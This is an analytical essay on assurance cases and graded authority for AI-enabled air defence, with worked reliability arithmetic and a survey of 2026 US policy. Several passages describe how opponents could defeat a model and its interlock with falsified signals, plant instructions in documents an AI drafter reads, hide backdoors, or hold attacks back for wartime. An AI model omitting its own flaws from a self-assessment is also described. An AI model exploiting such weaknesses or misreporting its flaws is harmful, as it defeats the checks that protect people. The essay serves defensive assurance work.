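The example is a small drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and the position signals those aircraft broadcast. Its assurance case treats the three sources as redundant, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. The card's proposed mitigation is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it also records that some of the drones cannot do this and that a risk of missing an aircraft remains. Marking the problem only as "mitigated" would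 leave out these limits.

When a system is under attack, the list of defeaters keeps growing. Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks on a language model will succeed, so they judge a case partly by how well it deals with new ones. In one of their examples, developers claim that a code-translation model is robust. The case also records a possible defeater, that attackers might exploit switches between contexts that the safeguards do not fully cover.

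Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that an assessor examines a case from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, the assessor judges whether the argument is sound and how strongly the evidence supports it. From the negative perspective, the assessor looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the defeaters that remain, which someone must accept before the case is complete.

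*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, calls for a plain-language explanation of why the system has the claimed properties, supported by stricter reasoning. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), most steps should be deductive, so that the subclaims together imply the claim above them. Reviewers also build counter-cases to counter confirmation bias. At the base, one team could make its strongest case that Release 7 will shoot down an airliner. If the team must rely on far-fetched assumptions, the commander has better reason to trust the original case.

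Some assessors also count defeaters, writing 18|20 when they have resolved 18 out of 20. This score doesn't show how much confidence has grown, and a spelling mistake in a test report counts as much as a false signal that defeats the interlock. A team could raise its score to 98|100 by inventing and resolving 80 trivial defeaters.

### Why confidences do not simply multiply

The commander may still want one figure for his confidence in the top claim. Suppose the claim depends on five subclaims and he is 95 per cent sure of each. Multiplying gives 77 per cent, which is correct only if his doubts are independent. If his doubts all come from doubt about the same simulator, the subclaims are probably all true or all false, and his confidence in the top claim should be about 95 per cent. If no two subclaims could be false together, his confidence should be 75 per cent.

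The same thing happens with safeguards that must all work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative caregiver robot with three safety layers that work 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time. If the layers fail independently, all three work 79 per cent of the time. If each pair fails together 2 per cent of the time, the figure is about 83 per cent, because the failures overlap more and there are fewer occasions when at least one layer fails.

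Shared failures do the opposite when one safeguard is meant to catch another's mistakes. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking evidence to decisions, uses bounds that require no assumption about dependence. If two safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, the chance that both fail lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The upper bound applies when the more reliable safeguard fails only when the other fails too. In that case, multiplying a and b can make the pair look far safer than it is.

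Engineers use common cause analysis to look for the causes of such failures. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an aircraft engine that bursts and throws debris into several components at once. The xSAP software adds each named cause to the calculation and treats the remaining faults as independent, so the result omits any cause that nobody names. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several causes that engineers could easily overlook, including shared software, communications, calibration and power.

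Copies of one AI model are especially poor backups for each other. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which either failed. Assuming the two agents failed equally often, the second succeeded on only about 5 per cent of the missions the first got wrong. Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad start makes the second agent's job harder. But switching one agent to a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, and choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

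Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest measuring how often components fail together, then calculating the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. In one four-stage system, extra measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 25 to 41 per cent. They also prove that guessing the pattern of dependence can be worse than measuring it, because more data may only make a wrong estimate more precise. Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers. None of the measurements would constrain an opponent who searches for an input that defeats every stage.

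Automated tools can apply a bad rule for combining evidence to every release. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes software that combines safety evidence and blocks releases that break a policy. In one of its examples, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the pair gets the lower score as a conservative estimate. That estimate can be too high. If the scores are the shares of attacked inputs each model gets right, the pair succeeds only when both are right, and their failures never overlap, then the pair succeeds on only 40 per cent of attacked inputs.

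There is one case in which assessors can safely multiply. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component A, backed up by a component B so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Let p be A's failure rate and q the probability that B is imperfect. The chance that both fail is then at most

p × q.

In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect does not depend on which input arrives, so the chance that both fail is at most the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 times and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that B is perfect, both fail at most once in 100,000 times.

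Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the assessor's beliefs about A and B may be linked. For instance, if she learns that the developers were careless, she should probably trust both components less. The claim that B is perfect must also cover attacks, because a flawless interlock will still allow a launch if an opponent can feed it a false position.

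### The base with and without a limit

With full delegation, the system may fire at any of the 10,000 objects it tracks each year, and the base needs the full 3 million clean trials.

Suppose the commander instead lets the system fire only inside a small zone above the base, which 100 of the 10,000 tracks enter each year. An interlock in the launcher blocks all other launches. He still tolerates one wrong engagement in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, split equally between the inside and outside of the zone.

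Inside, 0.005 errors a year over 100 tracks is a rate of 5 in 100,000, which takes about 60,000 clean trials to demonstrate. Outside, 0.005 errors over 9,900 tracks is about 5 in 10 million. An error there requires the model to order a wrong launch and the interlock to let it through. If these failures are independent, the combined rate can be met by a model that fails once in 1,000 tracks and an interlock that fails once in 2,000 attempts. Demonstrating those rates takes 3,000 clean trials of the model and 6,000 of the interlock.

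| | Full delegation | Zone, if failures are independent | Zone, if they may share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials inside the zone | Not separate | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Trials outside the zone | Not separate | 9,000 | About 6 million |
| Total | 3 million | 69,000 | About 6.1 million |

If failures are independent, the limit reduces the number of trials by 98 per cent. The true reduction is slightly smaller, because three results that each have 95 per cent confidence guarantee only 85 per cent confidence that all three are right. Raising the overall confidence to 95 per cent takes about 94,000 trials.

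The limit saves no time if the base waits for real traffic. Only 100 objects enter the zone each year, so collecting 60,000 tracks would take 600 years, compared with 300 years for the 3 million. The limit saves work only if the testers can stage, replay or simulate the tracks. If an expert needs five minutes to decide the right answer for each track, 60,000 would take one person 5,000 hours, or about three years, and 3 million would take about 150 years.

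### When one false signal defeats both

Suppose the model and the interlock rely on the same position signal. An opponent falsifies the signal, making an airliner outside the zone look like a fast, silent object inside it. The model orders a launch, the interlock allows it, and the interceptor's seeker finds the airliner. The chance that both safeguards fail is at least the chance that the false signal arrives, however reliable each safeguard was in its own tests.

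The commander allows one wrong engagement outside the zone in 200 years. An opponent who succeeds once a year would cause 200 times that many. Even without an opponent, if the two safeguards may share a cause of failure, testing them separately cannot rule out a joint failure rate of 5 in 10,000, which is a thousand times too high. The testers would have to run them together for about 6 million clean trials, twice as many as full delegation needs, so there would no longer be any saving. Even these trials would not show what an opponent could do deliberately.

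The base can recover much of the saving with a limit that doesn't use the signal. For example, a timer could destroy each interceptor before it can leave the zone. A false position could still cause a launch, but the interceptor could not reach an airliner outside. A timer is also simple enough that it may be perfect. If 30,000 clean trials show that the model orders a wrong launch outside the zone at most once in 10,000 tracks, the engineers must be 99.5 per cent sure that the timer is perfect under Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

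Neither safeguard protects an airliner that an opponent lures into the zone. The figure of 60,000 trials assumes ordinary traffic, so the assurance case still needs either red-team evidence or a rule that protects anything that could be an airliner.

### When an AI system helps write the case

Writing a detailed case is slow, so developers may be tempted to have a language model draft it, perhaps even the model they are assessing. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) warns that AI-generated material may appear coherent without supporting real human understanding. The Nimrod safety case, written long before language models, had a similar defect.

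A model that assesses itself may also miss its own weaknesses. Suppose the base's system has 20 serious flaws and the model finds and fixes 18. The assurance case will list 18 flaws, all fixed, and look complete because the model never listed the other two. A second copy of the model will probably miss them as well.

Repeated drafting can make this worse. If developers regenerate a weak argument until a reviewer accepts it, they select for drafts that persuade the reviewer, whether or not the argument has improved. A model can also distort a case by summarising only some of the test results. An opponent could plant instructions in a document that the model reads while drafting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recognises attacks on the assurance process itself as a source of risk.

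AI can still safely help find defeaters, a use that *Assurance 2.0* anticipates. Engineers don't need to trust a model to test its suggestion that a false signal could defeat the interlock, but a claim that no defeaters remain gives them nothing to test. The developers should therefore let only people who have seen the original logs decide that a defeater is resolved, and should keep every rejected draft.

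Barrett and colleagues also propose that the decision-maker write down what he does and doesn't understand. He would have to explain the case, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise his view. At the base, an examiner could ask the commander what the interlock does when the radar and the position signal disagree, then check his answer in the simulator. The method has had only a role-based trial on two scenarios, and nobody has yet given the proposed tests to a decision-maker.

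### Arguments for full delegation

Speed is the most familiar argument for delegating decisions to AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* cites improved speed against fast-changing threats as a benefit of military AI. Suppose a missile flies at 900 metres per second and the radar first detects it at 30 kilometres. It arrives in about 33 seconds, so a person who needs 40 seconds to approve an interceptor launch would be too late.

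This is a good argument against requiring human approval for that missile, but not against every limit, because an interlock takes a fraction of a second. The commander could let the system fire without approval only at objects faster than any airliner or friendly aircraft, and keep human approval for the rest. The argument is stronger when the safeguard needs slow information, such as a three-minute call to air traffic control. But an opponent can create that time pressure, so time pressure alone is a poor reason to skip the call.

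A second argument for full delegation is that jamming disarms a base that needs approval for every launch. Full delegation prevents this, but so does an interlock or timer inside the launcher, which needs no link. A rule that gives the system more authority when the link fails would be dangerous, because an opponent could then remove the human reviewers at will by jamming the link. The commander should limit what the system may do without a link to what the evidence about the system would justify with one.

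The strongest argument for delegating to the model is that people also make mistakes under the same attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what its system provided. If a crew would do worse than the model, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of comparative safety argument, in which developers claim that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces.

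Such a comparison can require few tests when people do badly. If crews fall for a false track in 30 per cent of staged attacks, nine attacks in a row without a mistake by the model are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does better than they do on attacks of that kind. But testers also have to include the attacks that work best on the model.

Even at equal error rates, the model and human crews can also pose different risks, because fifty crews will make different mistakes, whereas fifty copies of a model may all fail on the same signal at the same time. An unaided crew is the wrong comparison if the base could combine the model's speed with an independent limit, so human error can justify replacing the crew's judgement but not removing the timer.

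### Arguments for containment

The main argument for containment is that it needs less evidence than full delegation. The base example supports this only if the testers can produce realistic tracks and the limit does not share a weakness with the model. A limit that reads the same signals as the model may need more evidence. Srivastava would count a safeguard only after tests show that it works under realistic failures. Here, that means testing the interlock with false positions as well as correct ones.

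Containment can also reduce the loss when something goes wrong. For failures that lead to harm, Srivastava writes the expected loss as

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm.

A better model reduces the first factor, an interlock reduces the second, and a cap on launches can reduce the third. Srivastava nevertheless classifies a system by how bad its consequences could be without safeguards, and applies stricter rules if they could be severe or irreversible.

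The commander also counts harm that occurs without a technical failure. If an opponent lures an airliner into the zone and the system follows its firing rule correctly, this formula doesn't include the deaths. He needs a separate estimate for such cases, and he shouldn't rely on averages. Shooting down one airliner with 150 people aboard in 100 years averages 1.5 deaths a year, but that figure doesn't reflect the possibility that the shootdown starts a war.

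Limiting delegation can also lead to deaths. Suppose each interceptor stops a missile 70 per cent of the time, and misses are independent. With full delegation, the system might have time for three shots and let through about 3 per cent of missiles. If it has to wait until the missile enters the zone, it might get one shot and let through 30 per cent. A crew that can approve earlier shots would close some of this gap, unless an opponent jams the link. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly notes that a robot can create danger by stopping, for example while it is carrying a load.

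The commander therefore has to compare each limit against his tolerance for wrong engagements and his tolerance for hostile objects getting through. If the zone would let too many through, he could enlarge it for fast objects, add interceptors or demand better evidence to justify wider authority.

### Matching authority to evidence

Some researchers have proposed formal scales for this choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes six levels, T0 to T5, from no demonstrated trustworthiness to trustworthiness that lasts through controlled changes. A level applies to a particular system, task, environment and division of authority, so a supplier could not earn one for a model alone. Srivastava proposes five possible decisions and a rule against treating unresolved questions as safe, but nobody has tested whether his method improves decisions.

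The table below applies the same idea to the methods available to the base. The commander can choose a different row for each option, so the system might challenge aircraft without asking but need approval to fire at anything that could be an airliner.

| Degree of authority | Evidence that would justify it | Finding that should rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice only | Known error rates, and tests showing that staff can reject bad advice | Staff follow the advice even when independent information contradicts it |
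| Acts alone on reversible options, such as radio challenges | Tests in ordinary traffic and under attack, with a cap on repeated actions | An opponent can turn many minor actions into serious harm |
| Fires only after a person approves | Reviewers catch enough seeded errors at the workload an opponent could impose, using independent information | Reviewers see the same false data, or have too little time |
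| Fires alone inside an enforced limit | Enough clean trials for the errors tolerated inside, proof or strong tests of the limit, and red-team evidence that one attack cannot defeat both model and limit | The limit relies on signals an opponent can falsify, or the worst harm inside it is intolerable |
| Full delegation | Clean trials for the whole task (3 million at the base) or an equally strong justified argument, plus proofs, supply-chain checks and trained opponents that cover the stated adversary | Any unresolved attack that could cause intolerable harm, or a decision too rare to test and impossible to simulate credibly |

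## Granting, monitoring and withdrawing authority

Once the commander has chosen how much to delegate, someone has to accept the assurance case and be accountable for it. That person should not have written the case, and preferably should not be under orders to field the system this year. The acceptance should name the software release, the limits, the assumed opponent and the defeaters that remain open. It should also set an expiry date and list who may narrow or suspend the authority without asking first. Without an expiry date, the approval can easily remain in force after its evidence is out of date, because the traffic and the opponent keep changing even if the software does not.

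### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean approving each shot. It does not ban weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The directive requires testers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator, which is a form of bounded containment. The first requirement calls for the kind of adversarial testing the base needs, but the directive doesn't set a tolerable error rate or specify the adversary's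 resources. Two competent test teams could therefore disagree about whether a countermeasure that takes a captured copy and a year of computing is "practicable".

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a covered weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

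The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Software that only lists targets for people to approve seems to belong in the last group, although it may influence thousands of strikes. The base's air defence might also avoid the senior review. The 2023 text exempts weapons that defend a crewed installation against sudden or massed attacks, but only if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.

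### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year. Apparently no news report had announced the update by 2 December, but it may still exist, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without any announcement. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress may know more than the public.

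Outsiders can therefore only infer what the update changes, if it exists. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, which leaves little or no time for a person to approve the shot. He expects the policy to distinguish levels of risk and to change more often.

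NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the April doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. That also leaves a gap for the update to fill. The doctrine does make commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

### British rules and nuclear promises

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable AI*, applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It would therefore cover a target-list program, which probably falls outside the American directive. Responsible AI senior officers in the different parts of the Ministry of Defence oversee the work. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on their progress, which it calls "the start of a journey". A named officer gives people with doubts someone to complain to, but cannot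 replace a panel with the power to stop a particular weapon, which the US review provides.

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

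The American promise also covers the information that reaches the president, while the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could put forces on alert after an apparent missile launch without violating the Biden–Xi statement, even if the alert frightened the other side into attacking. A rival has no way to check compliance with either promise, and the United States made both under its previous administration.

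### How practice compares

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests the teams looked for them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

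We cannot infer the rate among the other 300 projects from ten selected ones, some of which were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a non-binding 2021 memo. Still, engineers have to plan for monitoring early, because nobody can later examine data that the system never recorded.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for this guidance had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained unfinished. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but had done neither by 22 October.

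Independent testing has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half, War on the Rocks reports, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A Senate bill would give a proposed robotics command its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command's testers would know the systems well but would work for the commander who wants to use them.

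The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. War on the Rocks attributes a similar deadline to the June memorandum, but the public text contains no such deadline. It only orders agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so they can adopt new models quickly.

Thirty days may be enough for a model that drafts routine letters, but at the base, a month in shadow mode would cover only about 820 objects. Even if the system made no failures, that could rule out only failure rates above about one in 270. Replaying 3 million recorded tracks would take a few days, if the base had them, but an eight-week red-team exercise would not fit within the thirty days.

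### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as KJZZ reports. This argument is worth taking seriously, because a base that waits two years for a better drone defence can be attacked in the meantime. His counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 requires commanders to weigh delay as a risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its other provisions: approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, legal reviews should take no more than ten days, and each service must reuse evidence that another has already accepted. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

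The commander should count the harm caused by delay as well as the hostile objects that get through. Interim approvals can be sound if each has an enforced limit and actually expires. Reusing test results saves work, but if the first test team missed a weakness, every base that relied on its report will have the same weakness. The memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. Approvals should require a signed list of accepted risks, so that officers with doubts don't face more paperwork than those without.

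### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks but insisted on being able to limit their use in fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wants humans to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

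According to The Cipher Brief, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted to develop, such as battlefield management and directing interceptions. He also said the company looked like an unreliable partner because it had questioned whether the military used its software properly in the raid on Venezuela's president. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted terms that allowed all lawful uses. The June memorandum goes further and requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The White House reportedly overruled the Pentagon to let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's models, under a contract that restricts their use on Americans' data.

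Other critics share Amodei's doubts. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. This result is a good reason not to rely on a language model's memory for a building's history, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well a purpose-built system tells an airliner from a missile. War on the Rocks also sees problems in letting a company set military policy, but argues that the Pentagon has a weak claim to be the sole judge of proper use while it lacks the means to test what it buys.

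This dispute is partly about evidence and partly about who gets to decide. Amodei's claim about reliability could be tested weapon by weapon, but neither side appears to have published such tests. The Pentagon has a point about who decides, because a supplier who can switch off the base's air defence adds another way for the defence to fail, and an opponent who broke into the supplier's network might find the same switch. But removing the supplier's veto also removes a check at a time when the Pentagon has fewer testers of its own. The base could keep the switch and give it to an officer who gains nothing from leaving the system on.

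### What to record and what to watch for

To use that switch well, the officer needs to know what the system has been doing. For every object, the log should record the sensor readings, software release, scores, any random draw, the monitor's decision, and what the reviewer did and when. It should also cover occasions when the system held fire, because if the system misses an attack, there is no launch to investigate. The system must not be able to alter the log. The Pentagon already has a similar requirement for software that its developers write with AI. Projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

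Drift is a gradual change in what the system encounters or how it responds. For example, a new model of hobby drone might become popular, an airline might change its route, or the radar might age. The kind of classifier that separates test inputs from real ones can also detect drift. If it can distinguish this month's tracks from the test tracks, the 3 million clean trials are becoming less relevant.

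Probing usually looks more deliberate. The same kind of drone might approach on ten nights, each time 50 metres closer, and turn back whenever the base challenges it. A useful measure is the number of tracks that come close to a decision to fire, about ten a year at the base. If these close calls are independent, chance alone will produce three or more in a month about once every 19 months, and four or more about once every eight years. An alarm set at four in a month would therefore go off by chance rarely enough for people to take it seriously.

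An opponent who sent one probing flight a month would usually stay below that alarm's threshold. Over a year, though, those flights would raise the expected count from 10 to 22, a total that would almost never occur by chance, so the base should use both a monthly and a yearly alarm. Neither alarm would detect an opponent who practises on a captured copy of the system.

### When to narrow or suspend authority

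The commander should decide in advance what action each warning sign will trigger. Otherwise he'll have to decide during an attack, while people urge him to leave the system on. These triggers suit a base that lets its system fire without approval only inside the small zone. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the base learns | What changes at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly engages an aircraft, live or in shadow mode | Every base with that release requires approval for all firing | A known cause, a repair and new tests |
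| The installed software does not match the approved release | The system gives advice only | A clean installation and an explanation of the mismatch |
| Independent sources disagree about an aircraft's position | Firing at that aircraft requires approval | Another independent source settles the question |
| Four close calls occur in a month, or 20 in a year | The base stops any planned widening, and analysts study the recordings | A harmless explanation, or a red-team test of the suspected attack |
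| Reviewers miss four of the year's 30 seeded errors | A second reviewer with separate information must also approve | Better results on new seeds |
| An opponent captures a launcher or a copy of the model | Every base with that release requires approval for all firing | A red team with the same copy fails within the opponent's likely budget |
| The red team succeeds within its stated budget | The system may not fire alone at the affected kind of object | A repair and a fresh red-team budget |

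One wrong engagement is enough to trigger the first row because a system that only just met the commander's limit would have a 1 per cent chance of making one in a year. Such an error therefore suggests that the system is worse than he thought or that somebody caused the error.

An opponent can set off some of these triggers, for example by jamming one of the position sources, so disagreement about one aircraft affects only that aircraft. Where a trigger affects all firing, the base should keep its simple verified program that fires only at objects faster than any airliner, so that a false alarm doesn't leave it defenceless.

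Reducing the system's authority should be easier than extending it. Any duty officer should be able to suspend that authority, but only the person who accepted the case should be able to restore it. The crew also needs to practise working without the system. If nobody has run the base by hand for two years, duty officers won't be able to use their power to suspend the system.

### What to test again after an update

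Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The counter-drone memo bars a military service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules are compatible only if the Pentagon counts retraining as a material change. It should, because retraining can alter any of the system's answers.

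| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained perception network | Clean trials, red-team attacks, backdoor checks | Proofs about the decision network, tests of the interlock |
| Retrained decision network | Proofs, clean trials, trained opponents | Measured errors of the perception network |
| New processor | Replayed tracks, monitor delay, proofs that depend on rounding | Records of the training data |
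| New rules of engagement | The written description, proofs of the new rules, seeded errors for reviewers | Measured sensor errors |
| New weapon or tactic on the opponent's side | The description of the adversary, red-team attacks | Clean trials in ordinary traffic |

The last row involves no update, so a base that retests only when its software changes would miss it. In the first row, the interlock's tests remain valid because the interlock does not depend on the network.

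Labelled tracks can also be reused, which saves experts thousands of hours of work, but the developers must never see them. If they adjust each release until it passes the same test, the score will rise even if the system is no better, so the base should add new tracks every time. It should also keep the previous release ready to reinstall, although doing so would restore any weakness that the update fixed.

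### Widening authority in stages

A cautious commander would start the system in shadow mode, then let it advise, then let it fire with approval, and only then let it fire alone in the small zone. At each stage he should widen only one thing, such as the area or the kinds of object, so that he can tell which change caused any problem.

Live experience alone will not justify the next stage. Only 100 tracks a year enter the zone, and a year without a wrong engagement is consistent with a wrong-engagement rate of up to 3 per cent. The base can learn more by comparing live tracks with what the replays and simulations predicted. If the sensors are noisier than the simulator assumed, the commander knows that his 60,000 simulated trials were too easy, even though nothing has gone wrong. Each stage also gives the crew time to learn how the system behaves before the next stage, when it could do more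 harm.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Years without an attack may persuade the commander that nobody can beat the system. Whether they should depends on how an opponent with a working attack would behave. Let w be the commander's initial probability that the opponent has one, and r the chance that he would use it in any given year of peace. After n quiet years, the probability that he has one is

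w(1 − r)^n / [w(1 − r)^n + 1 − w].

For example, w, the probability that the opponent has a working attack, might start at 50 per cent. If the opponent would use the attack in half of all years, ten years without an attack reduce w to 0.1 per cent. If he would use it in only one year in a hundred, w falls to 47 per cent. If he is saving it for a war, w stays at 50 per cent after ten years of peace.

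An opponent has good reason to wait, because the first use of an attack reveals it and the engineers may then repair the weakness at every base. An attack that could disable the air defences for one night is also worth far more on the first night of a war than in peacetime. The attacks that most worry the commander are therefore the least likely to appear in his peacetime records. The same is true of a backdoor, whether it arrived with the original model or in an update.

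The live record is still evidence about how the system handles accidents, vandals and ordinary traffic. To learn how it would handle a patient opponent, the base has to keep paying people to attack it with the latest tools and in exercises that imitate a crisis. The base could also keep a second decision rule in reserve so that opponents cannot study it, as armed forces do with some radar settings until wartime. Testers would have to try that rule out of the opponent's sight, and it would enter service with no live record.

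The pressure to widen authority will probably be greatest in a crisis, which is also when an opponent is most likely to use an attack it has held back. If ten quiet years have persuaded the commander to remove the timer that keeps interceptors inside the zone, the opponent has gained an advantage without attacking.
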